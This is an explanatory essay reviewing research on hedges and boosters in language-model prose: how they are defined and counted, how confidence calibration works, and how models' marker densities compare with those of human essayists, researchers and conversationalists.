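# Boosters and hedges in language model prose and their effect on reader confidence

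## What hedges and boosters are, and when a reader is miscalibrated

Hedges and boosters are words that express how confident a writer is in a claim. A chatbot asked for the capital of Mauritania might answer "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott", or "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". The first answer contains a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe"), the second is a plain statement, and the third contains a booster ("I'm 100% certain"). *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses these three answers to introduce a study of how language models, the programs behind chatbots, express confidence and how people respond.

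All three answers correctly name the same city as the capital. A reader who doesn't know the capital has to judge how likely each answer is to be right, mostly from its wording. She will probably give the hedged answer about even odds and treat the boosted one as close to certain. It is less obvious how she should treat the plain one. Whether these estimates are sound depends on how often the chatbot is right when it writes "maybe" and when it writes "100% certain", which she can't learn from a single answer. If the two rates are the same, she would do better to ignore both phrases.

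People often complain that language models sound more confident than is justified, and that their readers become overconfident too. This complaint combines claims about vocabulary, training, accuracy and psychology. Some of these could be true while others are false, so defining the terms first makes it easier to test each one.

### Hyland's categories

The usual starting point is the applied linguist Ken Hyland's *Stance and engagement* (2005). Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, 1.4 million words in all, for about 320 words and phrases, and examined the matches in context. In his account, a hedge shows that the writer withholds full commitment to a claim, so the claim reads as opinion rather than accepted fact, while a booster expresses certainty. Computer scientists often call hedges weakeners and boosters strengtheners.

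Hedges and boosters both belong to metadiscourse, the parts of a text that organise it or address its reader without adding to its subject matter. In an article about Mauritania, the population figures are subject matter, while "as noted above", "perhaps" and "you can see that" are metadiscourse. In *Metadiscourse*, Hyland divides it into an interactive group, which guides the reader through the text ("in addition", "to conclude"), and an interactional group, which expresses the writer's stance or engages the reader. Hedges and boosters are two of the five interactional categories. The last column of the table gives each category's marker density, the number of markers per 1,000 words, in the 240 articles.

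| Category | What the writer does with it | Examples | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | withholds full commitment to a claim | possible, might, perhaps | 14.5 |
| Boosters | expresses certainty | clearly, obviously, demonstrate | 5.8 |
| Attitude markers | shows surprise, agreement, a sense of importance and so on | unfortunately, remarkable, prefer | 6.4 |
| Self-mentions | appears in the text in person | I, my, our | 4.2 |
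| Engagement markers | addresses the reader or draws the reader in | consider, note that, you | 5.9 |

On average, academics hedge two and a half times as often as they boost, but the rate of boosting varies widely by field. Philosophers used 9.7 boosters per 1,000 words, while electrical engineers used 3.2. Anyone who says that a language model uses "too many" boosters should therefore specify which writers and what kind of text they are using as the standard.

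Human writers don't use hedges and boosters only to report how likely they think a claim is. A hedge can also show deference to colleagues and leave them room to disagree. A sociologist whom Hyland interviewed wanted to write in a strong, committed voice and said, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". If published scholars boost claims they privately doubt, boosters were an unreliable sign of a writer's confidence even before language models existed.

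### Words that pass for boosters

An intensifier raises the degree of a quality. "The effect is very large" describes a bigger effect than "the effect is large" but expresses no more certainty, and a writer can hedge it, as in "the effect may be very large". Bigger claims are easier to get wrong, so an intensifier can produce an overstatement without a booster. The literature doesn't always separate intensifiers from boosters clearly. In his later table, Hyland describes boosters as emphasising "force or writer's certainty", and a researcher who relies on the word "force" could count "very" as a booster.

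"Crucial" is an importance marker. In "sleep is crucial for memory", it means that sleep matters a great deal, but it doesn't indicate how sure the writer is. Hyland classes expressions of importance as attitude markers, which he describes as "affective, rather than epistemic", meaning that they express feeling rather than knowledge. But he classes "it is important to note that" as a directive, a type of engagement marker, because it addresses the reader.

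"Clearly visible" is harder to classify. In "the scar is clearly visible", the adverb describes how well one can see the scar, but in "clearly, the scar is visible", it is a booster. Whether a word is a hedge also depends on how it is used. Hyland contrasts a student's remark that "it is possible that" teaching one skill would improve another, where the writer is estimating a likelihood, with a sentence in which a scale "makes it possible to compare" two sets of results. The second use isn't a hedge because it describes what the scale allows people to do, but a program that only counts words scores the two alike.

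Some phrases sound like hedges but convey little about what is uncertain. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this performed hesitancy. One of his examples describes the relationship between consciousness and neural activity as "deeply nuanced" and without easy answers, which gives readers no basis for adjusting their confidence. His example of honest caution is "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." Readers can adjust their confidence here because they learn that only some studies suggest the effect and that it concerns only one kind of memory. The two kinds of wording are not always easy to tell apart. Bakhshi also lists "it depends on how one defines causation" as performed, but the phrase would be honest caution in a text that went on to give two definitions and follow each one through.

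### How a base model becomes an assistant

Much of the dispute is about whether the way developers train assistants changes their use of hedges and boosters. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 is asked to complete a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Next comes instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs an instruction with a target response (*Position*, 2025). In preference tuning, each example has a prompt and two responses, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected. Developers commonly use these comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement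 learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model on thousands of ranked comparisons, then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the comparisons themselves.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, so it is the obvious cause to suspect when an assistant's hedges and boosters differ from those of its base model. Many developers now follow it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics or programming. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for one openly published family of models: base training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words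 or pieces of words), then supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. The team also mixed instruction data into the later part of base training to prepare the model for these later stages. Even a base model may therefore have seen a fair amount of assistant-style prose, so comparing a model before and after tuning may not fully isolate the effect of tuning.

### Three places where calibration can fail

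Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of being right. Suppose a reader goes through 100 answers from an assistant and is 90% confident in each, and 60 of them are right. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Had she been 60% confident in each, her calibration would have been perfect, although she would still have had no idea which 60 to believe. Telling them apart is a separate skill, discrimination, which measures how well confidence ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The two can come apart in the other direction too. A reader who gives 95% to every correct answer and 85% to every incorrect one discriminates flawlessly, and her calibration is dreadful, since the answers she rates at 85% are never right. (Researchers usually condense such gaps into one number by averaging them over bands of confidence.)

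Confidence can mean the model's internal confidence, the confidence its wording conveys, or the reader's confidence in the answer. A model's internal confidence is a probability computed from its own workings, such as the probability it assigns to option B in a multiple-choice question. Linguistic calibration is the match between the confidence that wording conveys and how often claims worded that way are correct. Reader confidence is the probability that a person, after reading an answer, assigns to its being correct. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, examined 23 model variants in seven languages, asked native speakers how much confidence the wording conveyed, and concluded that internal, verbalised and perceived confidence "do not align".

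A model's probabilities can be calibrated even when its wording is not. For example, a model could assign 60% to answers that are right 60% of the time, but put "certainly" in front of every one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the wording can rise and fall with internal confidence but still express too much confidence throughout.

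Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time, and separate software rewrites each answer to begin with "probably". The wording may be fine even though the model is badly calibrated. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents software of this kind, which revises responses after the model produces them.

A reader can be miscalibrated even when the wording is accurate, if she skims past a "probably" and feels 95% sure. Overconfident wording won't mislead her if she knows the assistant's record and discounts every "certainly" to 60%.

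The confidence that a word like "probably" conveys depends on how readers interpret it. If every reader took it to mean 95%, it would convey 95%, and it would be odd to blame the readers for any miscalibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* treats the confidence of a wording as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers perceive. The mean represents the typical reader, and a narrower distribution means that readers agree more. On this approach, wording is miscalibrated when the probability the typical reader perceives doesn't match how often such claims are true. An individual reader can also be miscalibrated in ways that the typical reader is not.

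Terranova and colleagues had up to ten people per language give a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was to be correct. Across 80 answers worded with very low to high confidence, the bounds were far apart, averaging 39% and 61% in English, 47% and 69% in Italian, and 34% and 60% in Japanese. Since the phrases differed between languages, some of the variation between languages may come from the phrases rather than the people. The annotators also estimated how sure the AI seemed, which can differ from how sure they themselves became.

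### The argument

With these terms in place, the complaint about language models becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Models tuned to be assistants use too many boosters or too few hedges.
2. Preference tuning causes this.
3. The wording does not track correctness.
4. Readers treat the wording as evidence of how likely a claim is to be right.
5. So readers end up with the wrong confidence.

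Zhou and colleagues made most of this case in a single paper, with evidence about the models, the people who used them and the training data. They queried the models between June and November 2023, so their results describe older systems, and each premise needs checking against newer ones.

The first premise is less secure than its popularity suggests. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found fewer hedges and fewer boosters in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in those of British students. Bagni (2026), in *A Corpus-Based Comparison of Interactional Patterns in EFL Student and LLM-Generated Essays*, found more hedges and fewer boosters in LLM-generated essays than in those of Italian students, though the sample had only a dozen LLM essays. If "too many" means "more than people use", the half of the premise about boosters is doubtful, at least for essays. If it means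 "more than the model's accuracy justifies", a model that uses fewer boosters than a student may still use too many if it is often wrong. Word counts alone cannot show whether it does, since confident language does not by itself establish that a claim is overstated, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out.

The conclusion does not depend on the second premise, because an assistant's wording that misleads readers does so whatever its cause. The cause does matter for the remedy, since changing how raters compare responses would help little if the boosters came from somewhere else.

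The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. If boosted answers are right no more often than hedged ones, and readers rely on the boosters anyway, then they will trust some answers too much or others too little, however many boosters there are. Premise 1 gives the direction of the error, which is towards too much confidence. Premise 3 need not hold in its strongest form, because boosted answers could be right more often than hedged ones and still be right far less often than "certainly" leads people to expect.

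Rejecting premise 4 does not show that the reader is well calibrated either. Someone who ignores hedges and boosters and takes every bare answer as a confident one, as Zhou and colleagues' participants mostly did with plain statements, can be badly overconfident in an assistant that has never written "certainly". The conclusion might then be true even if the whole account of boosters is wrong.

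## How the density of hedges and boosters is measured

Most of the evidence on how language models use hedges and boosters comes from counting them. A researcher chooses a list of words and phrases, searches the texts for them, reads the matches in context to remove false hits, and divides the number of remaining matches by the total number of words. Six boosters in a 500-word answer give a marker density of 12 per 1,000 words. To judge whether that is high or low, the researcher does the same count on human writing of the same kind, ideally produced for the same task.

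### Choosing the words

Many researchers start from Hyland's list, but others have compiled their own, and the lists differ even on basic words. The hedge list in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), a study of peer reviews at AI conferences, includes "clearly", which Hyland counts as a booster, along with "if", "can" and "weird". Under this list, a reviewer who calls a paper "clearly flawed" would score as hesitant. "Clear" and "clearly" may have been included because of phrases such as "not always clear", which is also on the list.

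*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier sources into a "hedging lexicon" of 536 terms. Three reviewers then judged whether each term makes a statement more or less certain. They found that 386 terms made it less certain, 46, such as "definitely", made it more certain, and 104, such as "conclusion" and "atypical", did neither. More than a quarter of the terms were therefore not hedges, and a count that ignored direction would have counted "definitely" as a hedge.

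A booster list can miss words that express certainty and count words that are used in other senses. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of people and language models who were trying to persuade quiz takers to choose an answer. Their booster list came from a study of American English and consists largely of intensifiers, such as "very", "really" and "highly", rather than expressions of certainty. They concede that it was less reliable than their other lists because "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses. It also includes "largely", which is on their hedge list too. A separate list of "maximizers" contains "absolutely" and "totally", but none of the lists contains "definitely", which one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used repeatedly in the sample chats ("definitely New Zealand").

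Zhou and colleagues built their list from the models' own answers. They read through the answers, noted the expressions of confidence, and wrote search patterns to find them. Then they drew 100 matches at random and checked them by hand. They went through this process six times, until the patterns were over 90% accurate, and ended with 76 boosters and 105 hedges. The list includes phrases that a grammarian might not have thought of, such as "certainty level: high", which appeared 1,110 times. They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the list, which is fitted to replies to multiple-choice questions, mostly written under instructions to express certainty or doubt. The 90% figure measures how often a match was right, not how many markers the search missed.

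### Removing false hits

Even a good list produces matches that are not hedges or boosters, because most of its words have other jobs.

| Word | Counts as a marker | False hit |
|---|---|---|
| certain | "I am certain that the road is closed" (booster) | "certain people avoid the road" (some people) |
| certain | as above | "I am not certain that the road is closed" (a hedge) |
| may | "the road may be closed" (hedge) | "the road closed in May 2026" (a month) |
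| must | "the lights are on, so they must be home" (booster) | "visitors must sign in" (an obligation) |
| clearly | "clearly, the scar is visible" (booster) | "the scar is clearly visible" (easy to see) |

Negation causes the worst errors, because a search that counts "not certain" as "certain" misses a hedge and adds a false booster. It is also common. Among the most frequent expressions that Zhou and colleagues found, "completely certain" occurred 731 times as a booster, while "not completely certain" and "cannot be completely certain" together occurred 1,740 times. If they had searched only for "completely certain", about 70% of the matches would have been hedges.

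In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) converted research papers to lower case, stripped the punctuation and matched whole words from Hyland's categories. Matching whole words avoids counting the "may" in "mayor", but the other two steps remove clues to a word's meaning, such as the capital letter in the month "May" and the comma after "clearly".

These false hits hardly mattered for their purpose. They had a model rewrite 504 papers in a more confident and a less confident style, and wanted to check that it had done so. A paper that mentions May 2026 probably mentions it in both versions, so most false hits cancel out. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the more confident ones 0.8, a gap far too wide for mentions of May to explain. In a comparison between unrelated texts, false hits may not cancel out, because one set may contain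 more dates or more rules about what visitors must do.

The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, about a tenth of the 14.5 that Hyland found in his research articles. False hits can't explain the gap, because Hyland removed them from his count and any left in the newer count would only have raised it. The remaining explanations are differences in field, date and the exact words searched for, but the two totals aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Densities from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when both studies cite Hyland.

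One simple remedy is to stop counting the words that most often produce false matches. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019), which looked for uncertainty in sentences citing scholarly works, excluded "possible" and "whether" because they so often did not express it. But this also leaves out real hedges such as "it is possible that". Software that labels parts of speech can separate "May" the month from "may" the verb, but it can't separate the two uses of "certain" above, which are both adjectives, or the two uses of "clearly", which are both adverbs.

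People are good at telling whether a word is being used as a hedge. In *Crowdsourced Hedge Term Disambiguation*, Ulinski and Hirschberg (2019) asked online workers to decide which sense a word had in a given forum post. The workers agreed with one another 92.89% of the time, and their judgments were 96.65% accurate on a subset that experts had also labelled. Researchers can therefore get reliable labels without linguists, but checking every match in a large collection still takes a lot of labour.

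### Classifiers and model annotators

Instead of matching words against a list, a researcher can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled sentences how to label new ones. A common source of training data is the 2010 CoNLL shared task, a competition. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) describes the data as biology abstracts and articles, plus Wikipedia articles marked for "weasel words" such as "It has been claimed that", which doesn't identify who made the claim. That paper set out to study whether classifiers trained on this material would work on other texts. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) still listed generalisation as a problem. The problem may also affect chatbot prose, since an answer such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" doesn't look much like a biology abstract or an encyclopedia entry.

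Zhou and colleagues considered training a classifier and noted that it would be less transparent than a printed list of words. With the list, a critic can see why a sentence counted as boosted and can rerun the search without the words she objects to.

A language model can also serve as the annotator, as in Bakhshi's method, which requires a yes-or-no judgment about each sentence for each kind of marker. Using a model allowed him to separate doubt with a stated basis from performed hesitancy, which a word list can't reliably do. But Bakhshi did not fully check the model's judgments against human coders, so its error rate is unknown. It might also make different errors on model prose than on human prose, which would look like a difference between the writers. For a simple comparison of hedges and boosters, a printed word list seems safer, with a sample of matches from each set of texts checked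 by hand. A model annotator is worth the risk mainly for distinctions that depend on meaning.

### Dividing by length

Longer answers have room for more hedges and boosters, so raw totals are a poor measure of density. Zhou and colleagues reported the share of answers containing at least one marker, which works for short replies of similar length but otherwise tends to give longer ones higher scores. Bakhshi divided the number of markers by the number of sentences, which tends to give higher scores to writers of long sentences. Dividing by the number of words avoids both problems, but a few repetitive texts can still inflate the result.

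Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, proposed a measure called windowed prevalence, which is less affected by repeated words. Their example is "EuroQol", the name of a health questionnaire. If two prompts lead a model to write "EuroQol" repeatedly, the word's total count rises even if 99.9% of the model's texts never mention it. Counting the texts that contain the word avoids this problem, but models may write longer texts than people do, which gives each word more chances to appear.

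So from each text they take one window of 50 tokens, here roughly 50 words and punctuation marks, and record only whether the word occurs in it at least once. The position of the window is random, but it is the same relative position in the human text and the matching model texts. If c is the number of windows containing the word and R is the number of texts, the estimated prevalence is

(c + 1/2)/(R + 1)

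Adding one half keeps the estimate for a word that never occurs slightly above zero. This makes estimates for rare words more stable and prevents infinite values in some later calculations.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts, which gives 50,000 tokens in the windows. "Undoubtedly" occurs 40 times, once in each of 40 windows. "Definitely" also occurs 40 times, but five times in each of eight windows. Both have a density of 0.8 per 1,000 tokens. The prevalence of "undoubtedly" is 40.5/1,001, or about 4%, and that of "definitely" is 8.5/1,001, or about 0.8%. The second figure is lower because each text that uses a word adds 1 to c, however many times the word occurs in it.

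Prevalence, the share of text windows that contain a word at least once, is suitable for finding out whether a habit is widespread, and Juzek and colleagues also use it to measure what preference tuning adds. It is less suitable for studying the effect of repeated boosters, since a paragraph with five scores the same as one with a single "definitely". The team compares prevalences by subtraction, which also favours common words. A word that goes from 30% of windows to 35% scores higher than one that goes from 1% to 4%, although the second has quadrupled. The team acknowledges that ratios might capture such rises better.

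### Choosing the human baseline

Jiang and Hyland compared ChatGPT's writing with that of British university students. Pham's *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* compared it with 100 human-written research articles, using Hyland's model and a program called AntConc to find the markers. Because these standards differ, a model's density of hedges or boosters could be above one and below the other.

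The models in Bakhshi's study used 0.242 markers of grounded uncertainty or inference per sentence, compared with 0.283 for human experts and 0.182 for non-experts. Whether the models appear to qualify their claims too little or too much therefore depends on which group they are compared with. The prompt also told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never received, and Bakhshi thinks it probably raised the models' figure.

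The prompt can greatly change how often models express confidence. When Zhou and colleagues asked bare multiple-choice questions, 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence. Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking for their degree of certainty raised it to 65%. Researchers who used only one of these prompts could therefore conclude that models almost never mark their confidence or that they usually do, depending on which prompt they chose.

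Register, the variety of language that suits a situation, also matters. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared seven models with human writers in conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. They wrote a prompt from the topic and setting of each human text, and cut both the human and the model texts to about 400 tokens. Otherwise, a short model essay might include its conclusion while the extract from a long human article stopped in the introduction, and writers may hedge differently in those sections.

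The team measured 67 linguistic features together, so the results do not isolate hedges and boosters. Models from the Qwen family came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The team also reworded the prompts, but only for conversation. Changes in order, tone and formality altered the models' distances from human writing but not their ranking. Rewording a request may therefore matter less than asking for something different, such as a statement of certainty.

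Nieth and colleagues also measured how far apart two samples of human texts were, which gave them a baseline for the models. Hedge counts need a baseline too, because two groups of students answering the same question won't hedge at identical rates.

Juzek and colleagues matched their texts more closely. They gave each model the first half of a medical abstract and compared its continuation with the real second half. This holds the topic and register almost constant, but Nieth and colleagues object to continuation designs because the model only has to continue the pattern it is given. If the first half is full of "may" and "suggests", the model will probably keep hedging, and the test could miss a habit that would show in a fresh answer. The design also covers only the second halves of abstracts, where some words are more common than elsewhere. Both teams used human texts from before the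 release of ChatGPT, since later ones may be partly machine-written.

### Equal densities, unequal risks

Even a perfect count of boosters would not record which claims they strengthen. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks two chatbots whether it is safe to add ibuprofen. Each replies in 500 words with six boosters, so both answers have a density of 12 per 1,000 words. The first says plainly that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and uses its boosters on true but minor points, such as "ibuprofen is certainly available without a prescription". The second uses five boosters on similar points and the sixth in its false answer to the patient's question, "it is definitely safe to take them together".

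To tell the two answers apart, someone has to check their claims and work out which ones the patient will act on. Reading the matches in context would not be enough, because "certainly" in the first answer and "definitely" in the second are both genuine boosters. Deleting "definitely" would lower the second answer's density to 10 but would not change its dangerous advice.

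## Whether language models use more boosters and hedges than human writers

Jiang and Hyland found fewer boosters, hedges and attitude markers in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in those of British university students. The model was GPT-4, and its prompts were similar to the students', according to *llm style*, an annotated reading list by the statistician Alex Reinhart. In *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (2025), which covers 145 essays from each group, Jiang and Hyland also found that ChatGPT asked readers fewer questions and made fewer personal asides.

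ChatGPT used fewer of almost all the devices that show a writer taking a position in front of a reader, so neither it nor the human writers can be called bolder. Jiang and Hyland describe the resulting tone as more impersonal and expository. Essays with few hedges and few boosters presumably consist mostly of plain statements.

Language models use more hedges than these students, but not more boosters. Most other studies agree about boosters but disagree about hedges.

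### Other essay comparisons

Shalevska (2024), in *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing*, collected 100 essays by ChatGPT 3.5 on 100 topics (29,442 words) and 100 human-written sample essays (39,878 words). She searched them for five hedges ("possibly", "might", "may", "could" and "seem") and five boosters ("clearly", "definitely", "certainly", "claim" and "obviously"). ChatGPT used the hedges 5.39 times per 1,000 words, compared with 3.86 times for the human writers. The human writers used the boosters 0.80 times per 1,000 words, and ChatGPT never used them.

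Chance is unlikely to explain that zero, because at the human rate ChatGPT's essays would have contained about 24 boosters. But the list has only five words. It omits "demonstrate", one of Hyland's own examples, and oddly includes "claim", even though a writer who begins "Some people claim that" is usually distancing themselves from what follows. Removing "claim" hardly changes the result, though, because it accounts for only four of the 32 human boosters.

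ChatGPT 3.5 hedged more often than the human writers only because of the word "may", which it used 134 times, making up 84% of its hedges. Without "may", it hedged 0.85 times per 1,000 words and the human writers 2.43 times. The human writers used "may" and "could" about equally often, and also used "might" a good number of times. A slightly different list of five words could have made ChatGPT 3.5 look much more assertive than people.

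Bagni studied far fewer model essays but used a fuller list of markers. He gave ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 the six essay titles from an English exam at an Italian university, asked for about 200 words on each, and compared the 12 resulting essays with 58 that first-year students wrote by hand in the exam. The models used 10.8 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words, while the students used 7.3 hedges and 5.8 boosters. All 12 model essays contained at least one hedge, and five contained a booster. Among the students, 64% used at least one hedge and 62% used at least one booster.

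| Study | Model essays | Human essays | Hedges per 1,000 words, model and human | Boosters per 1,000 words, model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Hyland | GPT-4 | British university students | fewer in the model's | fewer in the model's |
| Shalevska | 100 by ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 sample essays | 5.4 and 3.9 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Bagni | 12 by ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 | 58 by Italian students | 10.8 and 7.3 | 1.9 and 5.8 |

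The 12 model-written essays in Bagni's study total fewer than 2,700 words and contain five boosters, so one booster more or less would change the rate by a fifth. He also read the students' essays closely for markers his list had missed and added those he found, which may have raised the students' rates relative to the models'.

Almost the whole gap in hedging in his figures comes from the compare-and-contrast essays, which were about learning English before and after the internet. In these, the models used 11.2 hedges per 1,000 words and the students only 2.4. Subtracting these essays from the totals leaves those that argued for a view or discussed one. There the models used 10.7 hedges per 1,000 words and the students 9.8, which is hardly a difference in a sample this small.

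The students also used more boosters when they had a view to defend, with 7.6 per 1,000 words in the argument and discussion essays and 2.4 in the others. The models used four boosters in the first group and one in the second. It looks as if the students adjusted both their hedging and their boosting to the title, while the models hedged at much the same rate whatever they were asked to write.

Bagni had set aside 16 further exam essays because he suspected that students had copied them from a chatbot. The essays had 8.9 hedges and 1.0 boosters per 1,000 words, close to the models' figures. This is weak evidence, though, since he had picked them partly for their polished academic English.

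Another comparison of learners' essays with a model's suggests, by contrast, that the model hedges less. *llm style* describes a study by Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024) that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same essay prompt as learners of English. The learners used more modal verbs, such as "may" and "must", and more epistemic markers, which are words that express how sure a writer is. Shalevska had found more hedges in essays by a GPT-3.5 model than in human ones, so differences between older and newer models can't fully explain the disagreement about hedges.

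Research articles are a harder test for a model because academics hedge so much. Pham found that hedges and boosters were among the most common interactional markers in both the 100 linguistics articles that ChatGPT generated and the 100 that humans wrote. This suggests that ChatGPT picks up the conventions of the genre, though it doesn't show that the densities were equal. The generated articles contained no self-mentions, and they often cited works that don't exist. An invented reference can make a claim look well supported, an effect that counting boosters wouldn't measure.

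### Continuing a human text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) covered many genres other than essays. They took roughly the first 1,000 words of each of 12,000 English texts and split each excerpt in half at the end of a sentence. They gave the first half to six models, which each wrote about 500 more words, and compared the results with the author's second half. For the four models that developers had tuned as assistants, the prompt asked for "the same style, tone, and diction". The two base models received no instruction.

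The team did this with two sets of texts. The first came from a corpus of American English whose distributors remove ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons. Because these gaps can confuse software that analyses sentences, the team assembled a second set from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and film and television scripts. This set contained 8,290 texts after the team dropped every text for which any model had refused or written something unusable.

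A program then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had defined. His categories don't match Hyland's. Biber's "hedges" are mostly approximations, such as "almost" and "something like", while he classes "may" and "might" as possibility modals, along with "can" and "could". His amplifiers and emphatics are mostly intensifiers, although a few, such as "for sure", are boosters. Downtoners lower the degree of something. In the table, 100% means a model used the feature as often as the human authors did.

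| Feature | Examples | Human authors, per 1,000 words | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | almost, something like | 1.3 | 50% | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Possibility modals | may, might, can, could | 5.7 | 144% | 104% | 111% | 116% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | it seems that | 0.7 | 131% | 179% | 140% | 128% |
| Downtoners | barely, nearly, slightly | 1.9 | 155% | 118% | 60% | 57% |
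| Amplifiers | absolutely, extremely, perfectly | 2.1 | 63% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
| Emphatics | really, a lot, for sure | 9.2 | 75% | 68% | 97% | 98% |

All four tuned models used far fewer amplifiers than the human authors. The results for emphatics and downtoners depend on the developer: OpenAI's models used fewer emphatics and more downtoners than people, while the Llama models used emphatics at nearly the human rate and downtoners much less. (The two base models were closer to the human authors on hedges and amplifiers, at 85% to 92%.)

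Reinhart and colleagues also compared how often models and people used individual words, which gives more direct evidence about boosters. Both tuned Llama models used "obviously" at less than 2% of the human rate. GPT-4o Mini used the intensifier "extremely" about 1/300 as often as people did.

These figures don't establish that the models hedged less than the human authors. The models' rates in the row labelled "hedges" are half to two-thirds of the human rate, but that row leaves out "may", "might" and "seem", which are among the most common hedges in English. The first three rows add up to 7.7 per 1,000 words for the human authors and between 8.0 and 9.8 for the four models. That sum isn't a proper count of hedges either, because it includes "can", which often describes an ability ("she can swim").

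The earlier objection to continuation designs applies here too, so these figures probably understate how much the models' usual style differs from human writing. The shortage of amplifiers is more striking because the models were given an example and told to copy it.

Biber's work suggests that some kinds of hedges and intensifiers might become rarer together because they are all typical of an involved, conversational style. In his 1988 study, whose figures Nieth and colleagues reproduce, hedges, amplifiers and emphatics belong to the same dimension, so texts with many of one tend to have many of the others. Tuned models write dense prose with many nouns, even when they continue a television script. A script that drifts towards the style of an encyclopedia will lose "almost", "really" and "absolutely" alike, and this need not reflect how certain its claims are. The same drift could explain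 why Jiang and Hyland found fewer hedges as well as fewer boosters.

### Conversation

There are fewer counts of boosters and hedges in chats, where most people encounter language models. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, used transcripts of role-played meetings in which four people design a remote control. They chose 199 turns in which the project manager was steering the discussion, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the five turns before each one, and asked it for a contribution of one to three sentences. They then compared the model's contributions with the project manager's turns.

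The managers' turns contained 116 hedges and Llama's contained 94. Llama's turns were longer, averaging 38.5 words to the managers' 23.5, so the difference in density is greater, at about 25 hedges per 1,000 words for the managers and 12 for Llama.

The team's method of choosing turns probably inflates the managers' figure. A turn could count as steering the discussion by containing a phrase such as "how might" or, if it was long enough, a modal verb. Since "might" is also a hedge, this rule favoured turns with hedges, and it didn't apply to Llama's turns. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for the assistants most people use.

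Liu and colleagues' persuasion experiment produced over 3,000 chats each from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and people who earned money by persuading. Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, relative to the length of its text. It also used fewer of the boosters on the researchers' list, which included many intensifiers. But it used more maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", and DeepSeek used even more.

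Some maximizers work as boosters ("that is absolutely right") and others only raise a degree ("completely full"). The team counted them without looking at the context, so the proportion of each is unknown. Even so, Claude hedged less than people and used more of the strongest words, which makes this one of the few results that fit the popular complaint. The task may explain much of the difference, because the models had instructions to persuade the quiz takers, and people who ask a chatbot a factual question don't usually give it such instructions. The human persuaders also wrote only about 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, and people who write that little may leave out adverbs of every kind.

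### Models released in 2025 and papers written since

The models named so far all date from 2024 or earlier, but *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) includes three from 2025, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models and GPT-4o each continued 1,227 academic articles from Reinhart and colleagues' collection. The team compared the continuations with 1,619 reports written by students on an introductory statistics course between 2021 and 2025, and with 278 articles by professional statisticians.

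A classifier trained on Biber's features to distinguish the models' texts, the experts' articles and the student reports from before ChatGPT classified 99.46% of the test texts correctly. The 16 features that contributed most to this result did not include hedges, amplifiers, emphatics, downtoners or possibility modals. Word length and first-person pronouns were much more useful.

Two hedging verbs on the list, "seem" and "appear", were typical of the older student reports, yet Reinhart and colleagues had found them more often in the tuned models' texts than in the human authors'. Both studies included GPT-4o, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The human writers also differed, with students describing a regression in one study and novelists, bloggers, journalists, academics and podcast guests in the other.

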